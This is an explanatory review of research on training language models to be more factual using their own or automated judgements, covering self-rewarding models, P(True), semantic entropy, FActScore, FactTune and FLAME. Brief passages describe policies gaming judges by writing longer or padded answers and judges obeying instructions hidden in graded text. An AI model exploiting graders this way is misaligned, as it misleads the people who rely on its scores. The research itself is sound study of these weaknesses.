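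On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose from 57% to 72%. The share that were both truthful and informative rose from 53% to 61%, so nearly half the gain came from answers that were truthful but uninformative. In a separate multiple-choice test, accuracy rose from 71% to 91% on harmlessness questions but only from 72% to 74% on honesty questions. Training on principles can make a model disclose that its knowledge is out of date, but it can't supply the missing knowledge. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Dromedary is limited by the knowledge in LLaMA and sometimes hallucinates in violation of its principles.

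Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, put grading back into the training loop and let the grader change along with the policy. They first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and graded each answer three times from 0 to 5, and the three scores were averaged. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair for DPO. The improved model then wrote and graded the data for the next round.

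Over two such rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions with GPT-4 as judge, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its answers also more than doubled in length, which may explain part of this gain, since judges tend to favour long answers. Agreement between its grading and human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. But its score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 35.5 to 31.9, still above the original Llama 2's 25.3.

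Yuan and colleagues attribute drops on such benchmarks to training prompts that had little to do with them. The grading rubric probably contributed too, since it awards points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none for correctness. It also includes an instruction to use web search, which the model couldn't do. The model thus became better at predicting what people like when it graded responses, but worse at recalling facts.

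All four methods reduce the human contribution, but each still depends on material from outside the model:

| Method | From the model being trained | From outside |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues | Responses to compare | 32 principles, human helpfulness labels, many human-written prompts, rewritten answers from a helpful model, harm labels from a feedback model |
| RLAIF with an identical judge, Lee and colleagues | Responses and, from a frozen copy, grades | Prompts from an existing dataset, grading instructions |
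| Dromedary, Sun and colleagues | Most prompts, reasoning, answers | 16 principles, 5 worked examples, 195 seed prompts, an instruction to write at length |
| Self-rewarding, Yuan and colleagues | Answers and grades | 3,200 human-written examples, human rankings to select the grading examples, a rubric, new prompts from Llama 2-Chat, Claude 2 to decide when to stop training |

Llama 2-Chat was itself trained with human feedback, using more than a million annotations. Only Dromedary and the identical-judge test used training data that did not depend on a model people had already aligned. The judge in that test had been trained to follow instructions but had no earlier reinforcement learning.

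### Why facts are harder to judge

A reader can usually tell from a response alone whether it is rude, dangerous or badly organized, but judging whether it is true often requires knowledge that isn't in the text. For example, two biographies of Yo-Yo Ma might differ only in his birthplace, with one correctly giving Paris and the other Lyon. A judge with no information about his birthplace has no basis for choosing between them, while a judge that has wrongly learned Lyon will choose the false biography every time, and training on its choices will teach the policy the same mistake.

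*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, a 2025 tutorial, describes human feedback as noisy with little bias and AI feedback as biased with little noise. It also cites a 2024 study in which basic RLAIF made a model more harmless but sometimes less correct. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share, so adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes.

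The problem is worst when a model judges itself, because the belief that produced a false answer also determines its grade. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which the reward is the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer. Suppose a model gives a wrong birthday a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.2. The wrong date gets the higher reward, −0.5 against −1.6. Under the earlier formula for the best policy, training with $\beta = 1$ squares these probabilities and then rescales them, so the wrong date goes from three times as likely as the right one to nine times. If the right date had been more likely at the start, the same training would have strengthened it instead.

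### How reliable are model judges on facts?

Model judges agree with humans fairly well when they are given the correct answer. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a GPT-4o judge was given the correct answer and a typical incorrect one. On 235 responses, it agreed with one human rater 90.2% of the time and with another 86.0%. Finer grading is harder. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) had judges, also given the correct answer, sort 330 answers into correct, incomplete and incorrect. On the stricter of its two measures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the human grader 68.7% of the time, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B at most 54.2%.

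Those models are now old, and a more recent check went better. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a study of questions about the EU's AI Act, a human reviewer agreed with the model judge in all 50 sampled cases, though a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of around 6%. Expert reasoning has proved harder to grade than facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a model graded other models' answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam, and its grades differed substantially from the human examiners' grades.

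The type of error a judge makes matters as much as its overall error rate. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on questions about statutes and found 88.3% agreement. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers, often for being underspecified, and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. Since 72% of the answers were correct, it passed 85% of the correct answers and about 3% of the incorrect ones, and fewer than 2% of the answers it passed were false. On harder questions, where a policy is right only 10% of the time, the same judge would pass about 8.5 correct answers and 2.9 false ones in every hundred, even if it judged correct and incorrect answers as accurately as before. A quarter of the rewarded answers would then be false.

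Judges tend to accept too many wrong answers when they have no reference answer, according to research cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. When given a reference, they mark down correct answers that it omits. They also don't always follow the reference, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines failures that stem from the judge's own knowledge.

Most of these studies test a judge on answers that were not optimized against it, but training optimizes a policy's answers to score well with the judge. *SoK* (2026), a review of automated grading in law, lists several weaknesses that a policy could exploit. Judges favour long answers, follow instructions hidden in the text they are grading, and give higher scores to answers optimized to fit their biases. A policy trained on a judge's overall verdict can therefore score higher by writing longer or more expert-sounding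 answers, without becoming more accurate.

There is less room for this when a model evaluates single claims than when it chooses between two long answers. Later work on self-alignment for factuality bases the reward on the probability that the model gives to "True" when it evaluates a claim, known as P(True), so the quality of the reward depends on how well the model knows its own errors.

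## Can a language model tell when it is wrong?

A language model's confidence in an answer is often a useful sign of whether the answer is right, so researchers can detect many factual errors using the model alone. Self-alignment for factuality depends on this. Researchers measure confidence by asking the model for a verdict or a probability, or by sampling many answers and checking how much they agree. None of these methods catches a false answer that the model gives every time.

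### Asking the model about its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard way to test whether a language model can tell when it is wrong, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested four of Anthropic's models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly before any preference training. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. But when "none of the above" replaced the last option, accuracy and calibration both dropped sharply. A model can do well on an ordinary multiple-choice question just by comparing the options, which is easier than judging one answer alone.

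P(True) tests the harder ability. The model first answers a question in its own words. It then gets a second prompt with the question and the proposed answer, which it must label (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). In one example, the question is who the third US president was, and the proposed answer is James Monroe. The prompt can also list several of the model's other attempts, such as Thomas Jefferson and John Adams. This helped the models judge short answers, but helped less with code and long math solutions.

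For the 52-billion-parameter model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. The method needed some human help, because P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt. The best results used 20 examples with the correct verdicts filled in. Models of every size also judged answers from smaller models more accurately than their own. A model's own wrong answers are hard for it to reject because it already treated them as plausible when it generated them.

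Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict the probability that they could answer a question, before seeing any proposed answer. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, the model wrote 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the target was about 0.67. Training P(IK) this way requires a set of questions with known answers, which P(True) needs only for its examples.

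P(IK) rose when the prompt contained relevant information. The model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised this to 78%, although P(IK) training had not included prompts with such articles.

P(IK) transferred unevenly to other kinds of task. The table shows how well it separated questions the 52-billion-parameter model could answer from those it could not. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model could answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen question it could not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

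| Test task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Calibration transferred worse than ranking. On story completion, the model trained on trivia gave low scores to nearly everything. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still unable to rank its answers. If half of its answers are right, a constant confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Ranking matters more for preference pairs, because a pair depends only on which response scores higher.

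P(IK) might also reflect how hard a question is in general, rather than what a particular model has learned. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two models of equal size, trained on different text, and compared their scores on 1,476 trivia questions that exactly one of them answered correctly. On average, each model's P(IK) was only about 6 percentage points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other got right. The scores therefore contain only a little information specific to the model.

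### Comparing repeated answers

A model that has learned a fact well tends to repeat it, while invented details tend to change from one attempt to the next. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this to check long answers without a reference. The method generates a main answer and 20 other answers to the same prompt. A language model then checks each sentence of the main answer against each of the other answers and outputs "yes" if that answer supports the sentence and "no" if it doesn't. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the average is the sentence's hallucination score. If 15 of the 20 answers support a sentence, its score is 0.25.

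They tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators had found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. When ChatGPT judged the support, the scores averaged over each passage had a correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings, compared with at most 0.58 for measures based on the probabilities GPT-3 gave to its words. With only four samples, the correlation was 0.73 when GPT-3 judged its own text and 0.76 when ChatGPT judged it.

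The correlation rose to 0.86 when Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with a real reference, the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article. The samples were most clearly worse than the Wikipedia text at finding serious errors in partly accurate passages, where a training signal would be most useful.

For short answers, a simpler approach is to count how many different answers the model gives. But the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If each wording counts as a separate answer, the model looks very uncertain, although it answers Paris 90% of the time.

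Their solution, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning. An entailment classifier like those used for summaries compares the answers in pairs, and two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. On 300 hand-labelled examples, this test was right 92.7% of the time for trivia and 95.5% for questions about a supplied text. The entropy of the groups is then

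$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to question $x$ falls in group $c$. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the share of sampled answers in each group can stand in for them.

Suppose a model answers "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" 20 times, with 14 answers meaning Paris, 4 meaning Lyon and 2 meaning New York. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

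$$\text{SE} = -(0.7\log 0.7 + 0.2\log 0.2 + 0.1\log 0.1) \approx 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 \approx 0.80$$

in nats. If all 20 answers agreed, the entropy would be 0, and if all 20 differed it would be $\log 20$, about 3.0. The value of 0.80 describes the question and is the same whichever answer the model finally gives. A reward that has to tell "Paris" from "Lyon" needs the shares themselves, 0.7 and 0.2.

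*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) compared semantic entropy with P(True) on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for predicting wrong answers, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without grouping. All of the models had been tuned to follow instructions or to chat, unlike most of those in the Anthropic study, and this tuning may have put P(True) at a disadvantage. P(True) also seemed to improve with model size, so the difference may be smaller for today's models.

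The same team adapted the method to biographies. A program split each biography into claims and turned each claim into questions, and GPT-4 answered every question three more times. On 150 claims about 21 people, this detected errors better than P(True) did. The method can make mistakes when grouping answers by meaning. When some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, it treated them as different and reported uncertainty where there was none.

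### Is judging easier than generating?

Training a model on its own verdicts can help only if those verdicts contain information that its ordinary answers don't already reflect. The usual reason to expect this is that "recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them", as *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) puts it. The paper compares this to problems in computer science whose solutions are easier to check than to find.

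To measure the difference, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write two answers and choose the one it rated less likely to contain a flaw. If the chosen answers are better than average, the model can recognize better answers than it reliably writes. They were better on nearly every task, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. But the tasks were summarizing a passage, adding numbers, alphabetizing words, solving logic puzzles and answering reading comprehension questions, where the prompt contains everything needed to check the answer. The researchers also warn that evaluation is not always easier than generation.

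Later tests were less encouraging. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, found that models were not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing a good answer in the first place. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation-verification gap as the gain in accuracy from keeping only the answers a model rates highly:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy after filtering} - \text{accuracy before filtering}$$

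If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 68% of the ones it rates highly are right, the gap is 8 points. On math problems, small models had no gap or a negative one. When models were asked for their verdicts in suitable ways, the gap, measured as a share of the possible improvement, grew with the computing power used in pretraining. But on tasks that depend on retrieving information, most models gained nothing from their own verdicts.

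A plausible reason facts differ from math is that a model can check a calculation by redoing its steps, but it has no steps to redo for a birthplace. Its answer and its judgment of that answer both rely on what it learned about the person. The model can still be better at judging answers than at producing them if recognizing a fact takes less training than recalling it, as it does for people who can pick a name from a list but can't produce it unaided.

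In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. After each pass through the data, they tested whether the models could answer questions about the facts, and whether they could accept a right answer and reject a wrong one. In every model, the ability to judge answers appeared before the ability to produce them. For a time, some models judged answers well above chance while almost never producing the right one themselves. Further training on unrelated facts also damaged recall much more than judgement.

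GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same pattern when asked about real stock index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor recognize the right number for events with little coverage. With more coverage they could recognize it but not state it, and with the most coverage they could do both. Self-evaluation should therefore help most with facts that a model has seen often enough to recognize but not to recall.

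These results are compatible with the weaker ones on self-improvement because Davidson and colleagues mostly tested models on wrong answers supplied to them. Self-alignment needs a model to reject its own wrong answers, which the Anthropic study had already found harder to judge. Judgement also failed when the researchers retrained a model with a new answer to an old question. The model began to give the new answer but still accepted both as true, so a self-evaluated reward could approve outdated claims.

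This kind of training may also fail to bring out some of what a model knows, because a reward can't strengthen an answer that never appears among the samples. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that models encode more facts than their answers express. In extreme cases, a model reliably ranked the right answer above wrong ones but was unlikely to produce it even once in many attempts.

### How preference training affects calibration

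Most models that people use have had preference training, which tends to make their probabilities overconfident. The earlier formula for the best policy shows why. Suppose a calibrated model splits its answers 60% to 40% between two dates, and the reward favours the first by 0.3 because it sounds more plausible. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the first date by $e^3 \approx 20$. The model then gives that date about 97% of the time, although the date is right in only 60% of such cases.

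Reward models can make this worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that they often favour confident responses, correct or not. According to research cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are also significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. The wording of a self-evaluation prompt can therefore change the reward.

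Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. The model's log-probabilities are divided by the temperature before they are converted back to probabilities, so a 95% probability for "True" becomes about 76%. The model still ranks the two options in the same order but is less confident. They cautioned that more intensive training might cause distortions that no single temperature can correct.

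A model can also state its confidence in words or numbers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which is separate from their work on factuality, compared several methods on chat models. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 as expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. A perfect score is 0.

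| Source of confidence | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Science exams (SciQ) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 10 samples that agree | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True) | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Stated probability, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated probability, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

In the last row, the model listed four possible answers with a probability for each, and the one it rated most probable counted as its answer. Considering alternatives makes people less overconfident too. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern, but stated confidence helped Llama-2's chat version less consistently. P(True) did worst on all three tests for GPT-3.5, so a result from a pretrained model may not hold for its chat version.

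Recent studies confirm that pretrained models are better calibrated than chat models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that pretrained models are well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, even though they are trained only to predict words. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the pretrained Llama 2 was well calibrated on each wording of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording. These results are a reason to use the pretrained model's confidence estimates even when training a chat model.

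*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that models that reason at length before answering still state too much confidence on factual questions. In one example, a model gave 90% confidence for a wrong answer. A probe on the model's activations was well calibrated on the same questions. Fine-tuning the reasoning model Qwen3-14B to state the probe's estimates reduced its calibration error from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.542 to 0.113 on unfamiliar ones.

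*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Inside the models it studied, the signals for accuracy and stated confidence were almost unrelated, because their directions were nearly perpendicular. A model can therefore encode that an answer is probably wrong and still state high confidence in it. This supports the premise that models contain more information about their errors than they express, but a probe that extracts this information normally needs training on answers already marked right or wrong.

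For reasoning models, it also matters whether confidence is measured before or after reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the model's confidence beforehand that it can solve the question from its confidence afterwards that the answer it gave is correct, and trains the two estimates on different targets. The distinction resembles the one between P(IK) and P(True).

### False beliefs that a model holds consistently

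Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy only for what they call confabulations, errors that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, a model may name the right target of a cancer drug on one attempt and a similar but wrong target on the next. They say the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong because its training data were wrong.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even though they have learned the right one. A later study, *HACK* (2025), found high certainty in 9% to 43% of the errors models made despite having learned the right answer, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. In these cases, a different prompt may still produce the right answer.

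A model that has learned only the false answer has no correct one to bring out. Common misconceptions are the most likely source of such false answers, because pretraining teaches a model to imitate what people write. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't separate the truth from what humans say. But their large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when they could see the answer options, so a misconception doesn't always produce high confidence. Misconceptions produced high confidence much more often when GPT-3.5 had to answer in its own words, as the calibration errors above show.

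Suppose a model answers "Lyon" all 20 times when asked where Yo-Yo Ma was born. The semantic entropy is 0, SelfCheckGPT rates the answer as fully supported, and P(True) is probably high. A model that correctly answers "Paris" 20 times gets the same scores, so distinguishing the two requires outside information.

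## How are automated fact checks turned into training data?

A fact checker supplies outside information that a model's confidence lacks. The best-known checker for long answers is FActScore, which Min and colleagues built to evaluate models. Tian and colleagues then used its scores to make preference pairs and trained a model on them with DPO. The main experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used Meta's Llama models, mostly with 7 billion parameters. Their percentages are out of date, but later methods reuse many of their steps.

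### How FActScore checks an answer

Tian and colleagues give the example of a biography in which Yo-Yo Ma is a flutist born in Paris in 1951. FActScore processes such a text in four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims: Ma plays the flute, he was born in Paris, he was born in 1951.
2. A search program finds passages in Wikipedia that bear on each claim.
3. A second language model reads the passages and the claim, followed by "True or False?". The claim counts as supported if "True" gets the higher probability.
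4. The score is the share of supported claims. Ma is a cellist born in 1955, so only the claim about Paris passes and the score is 1/3.

For an answer $y$ with a set of claims $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. Prompts it declines to answer don't count.

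Min and colleagues checked individual claims because sentences are too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Human checkers found that, on average, 58.3% of the claims in a ChatGPT biography were supported, ranging from about 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Claims near the end of a biography were also wrong more often than those near the start.

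The best automated versions came within 2 points of the human scores, but this overstates their reliability because it compares averages over many biographies, in which wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. Random verdicts would have come within 9 points of the human scores for both ChatGPT and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Training compares individual answers, where these errors cancel out much less. When used as a checker, ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than a small Llama model combined with a second, word-level check, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. The Llama combination's mistakes were more evenly balanced, so its averages were often closer to the human ones.

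### From scores to preference pairs

Tian and colleagues call their reference-based method FactTune-FS. They had a Llama model write several answers to each prompt, scored every answer with FActScore, and paired up all the answers to the same prompt. In each pair, the higher-scoring answer was the preferred one. They first trained the model to imitate all the sampled answers, then trained it on the pairs with DPO.

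With $m$ prompts, $n$ answers to each and $k$ tied pairs, the number of preference pairs is

$$m\binom{n}{2} - k$$

Each of the 296 training prompts for biographies had ten answers, which make 45 pairs, so the prompts yielded up to $296 \times 45 = 13{,}320$ pairs. The medical set had six questions about each of 150 conditions, or 900 questions. Each question had six answers, which make 15 pairs, so the set yielded up to $900 \times 15 = 13{,}500$ pairs.

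Pairing uses each scored biography more than once, in up to nine pairs. The biographies required only 2,960 scored answers, which would cost about $60 at two cents each. This reuse also spreads the checker's mistakes, because one misjudged claim can reverse several labels. The labels also ignore the size of the difference between scores, so an answer that scores 0.81 is preferred over one that scores 0.80 just as it would be over one that scores 0.40.

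The table shows the results for Llama-2 7B on people and medical conditions that were not in the training data. The counts come from FActScore, and a claim in a medical answer also had to be relevant to be scored as correct.

| | Biographies: correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct | Medical: correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5% |
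| Meta's chat version | 19.03 | 6.41 | 74.8% | 9.63 | 5.50 | 63.6% |
| FactTune-FS | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3% |

The paper's main result is that FactTune-FS had an error rate of 10.5% on biographies, compared with 25.2% for the chat version, a relative reduction of $(25.2 - 10.5)/25.2 \approx 58\%$. The same calculation gives 40% for medical questions. The model also made more correct claims per answer than it did with supervised tuning, so it did not become more accurate just by writing less.

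The comparison with the chat version favors FactTune-FS, because Meta trained the chat version for general conversation, while FactTune-FS trained a separate model for each task. When Tian and colleagues applied their method to the chat version, the share of correct claims rose from 74.8% to 83.1% on biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% on medical questions. The error rate fell by about a third on biographies and an eighth on medical questions.

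FActScore also provided the training signal, so the gains could have come from exploiting its mistakes. To test this, the researchers paid people to count the errors in answers from Llama-1 7B. The share of claims the checkers accepted rose from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies, about the same gain as FActScore showed. On medical questions it rose from 66.2% to 83.8%, a gain of 18 points compared with FActScore's 27. Most of the improvement was therefore real. But the checkers worked from an assigned Wikipedia article, so they would have missed any errors in the article.

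Training also made the sentences in the answers simpler and more direct, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order. GPT-4 rated the FactTune-FS answers as less conversational in 77.5% of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama-2.

### Why correct answers can teach a model to invent

Training a model to imitate correct answers written by people can make it less accurate if those answers contain facts the model hasn't learned.

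Training a model on correct answers can teach it to guess, as OpenAI co-founder John Schulman explained in a 2023 talk summarized by The Decoder. Suppose the training data include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that learned this in pretraining learns to state what it knows. But if the data also ask for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, a model that never learned the title is rewarded for answering "Solo" anyway, so it may learn to give a specific answer whether or not it knows one. The people who write training answers can't avoid such examples because they can't see which facts the model has learned. Copying a stronger model's answers has the same drawback. Leo Gao had made a similar argument in 2021, in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, that a model imitating people who have more information will guess what is missing and then act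 as if it had seen it.

In an essay that expands on the talk, Goldberg (2023) explains why reinforcement learning should avoid this. The model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. An invented answer is sometimes right by luck but usually gets a low score, so inventing answers is a poor strategy in the long run.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on a version of Google's PaLM 2. They asked the pretrained model each question 170 times, using ten prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

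The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. With an even mixture of the two, accuracy on new test questions was 43.0% when training stopped early, after the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned the rest, and accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. Across the mixtures, test accuracy had a close to linear relationship with how much of each kind the model had learned. Learning another tenth of the training set raised accuracy by about 0.7 points if the facts were known and lowered it by about 0.8 points if they were unknown.

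Training only on unknown facts lowered accuracy the most. On questions the pretrained model had always answered correctly, accuracy was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after full training. Removing the unknown examples or changing their answers to "I don't know" largely prevented the decline. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta later matched the tuning examples for Llama 3 to what the model had learned in pretraining.

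Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that when a model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the answers to the unfamiliar questions in its training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on multiple-choice questions so that the answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model then split its guesses between B and C. When all four letters were equally common in training, it spread its guesses over all four. A model that can't learn the individual answers can still lower its training loss by learning which kinds of answer are common.

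A reward model trained on automated fact checks can learn to favor unfamiliar claims, depending on whose answers it learns from. Kang and colleagues considered FActScore too slow and expensive to score every answer during online training, so they used it to label examples for a reward model. Each correct claim added 2 points and each wrong one subtracted 3. One reward model was trained on biographies by GPT-3.5, which included correct facts that Llama-2 had never learned, and it learned to score unfamiliar claims highly in general. Another was trained on Llama-2's own biographies, where unfamiliar claims were mostly wrong, and it learned to give them low scores. Before reinforcement learning, 47% of the claims in the policy's biographies were true. This rose to 53% with the first reward model and 64% with the second. For plots of books and films, the share rose from 45% to 54% with the first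 and 80% with the second.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) dispute part of Schulman's explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They taught a small model the countries of up to a million made-up places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model's accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 points with a million realistic names, but never by more than 4 points with codes. If new facts only taught the model to answer whether or not it knew the answer, the form of the names should make little difference. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things.

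However, they tested only questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning. Their results explain how a model loses facts it knew, while the experiments with B and C concern how it handles facts it never knew, so both explanations may be right. In their tests on real facts, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by about 15 points. They reduced this interference by adding a penalty for moving away from an early snapshot of the model, much like the KL penalty. Accuracy then fell by only about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts.

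### FLAME: changing both stages of training

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem in the two standard stages of training a chatbot, supervised tuning followed by preference training. They began with biographies written by the pretrained Llama-2 7B. Giving the model relevant passages made its biographies much more accurate, so the improved biographies seemed ideal as training data.

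| Model | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with passages to read | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Supervised tuning on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Supervised tuning on biographies written with passages | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with passages to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

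Training the model to imitate the more accurate biographies made it slightly less accurate. Using them as the preferred answers in DPO was far worse, raising wrong claims to 34.9 per biography. Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts the model didn't know. It could learn to write in as much detail, but without the passages it had to invent much of it. This also helps explain why FactTune-FS works, because both answers in each of its pairs come from a Llama model and the preferred one contains mostly facts that such a model can already produce.

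FLAME applies this lesson to a general assistant built from Llama-2 70B. The baseline followed the self-rewarding recipe described earlier. Lin and colleagues changed both stages, but only for requests that the model itself classified as calling for facts. These include a request for a brief history of coffee, but not one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon.

- In supervised tuning, the pretrained model writes its own answers to factual requests, guided by five similar examples. Human answers remain the targets for everything else.
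- In preference training, factual requests get an additional pair. A checker that uses retrieved passages scores four answers, and the most accurate one is preferred to the least accurate. The researchers discard the pair if the two answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction.

FLAME raised FActScore on biographies from the baseline's 42.3% to 47.9%. Wrong claims fell from 35.0 to 28.5 per answer, and correct ones rose slightly, from 24.6 to 25.9. On two sets of more varied factual requests, FActScore rose by 7.1 and 6.0 points. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 preferred FLAME's answers to the baseline's 51.2% of the time, so the gain in accuracy did not make the model less helpful.

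The change to supervised tuning helped more than the change to preference training, raising the biography score to 46.3% rather than 44.9% when each was made alone. Using separate pairs for helpfulness and accuracy was also important. Standard preference training had lowered the score from 44.7% to 42.3% because it favoured longer answers with more errors. Training on accuracy pairs alone raised the score to 47.1%, but GPT-4 then preferred the model's answers to the baseline's only 40.8% of the time.

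FLAME reduced the loss of factual accuracy from chatbot training but did not eliminate it. The pretrained Llama-2 70B, given a few examples in its prompt, scored 53.1%, higher than any version trained as a chatbot, although it wrote only about half as many claims per biography as FLAME.

### What FActScore cannot see

FActScore measures precision, so it doesn't penalize omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that describes how she was excluded from the line of succession but not how she returned to it and became queen. Such a biography can be misleading even if every claim in it is correct. The score also doesn't reflect how much a model tells the reader. Two small chatbots, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored about 40%, but Vicuna made 46 claims per biography and Alpaca only 17.

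Trivial claims raise the score as much as important ones. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the checker, lists equal weight for every claim among the method's basic assumptions. If eight of a biography's ten claims are right, it scores 80%. Adding ten safe statements, such as that the person had a career and received attention for it, raises this to 90% without correcting either error. Training a policy on such scores therefore rewards padding. Later checkers such as VeriScore extract only verifiable claims, but these can still include obvious ones.

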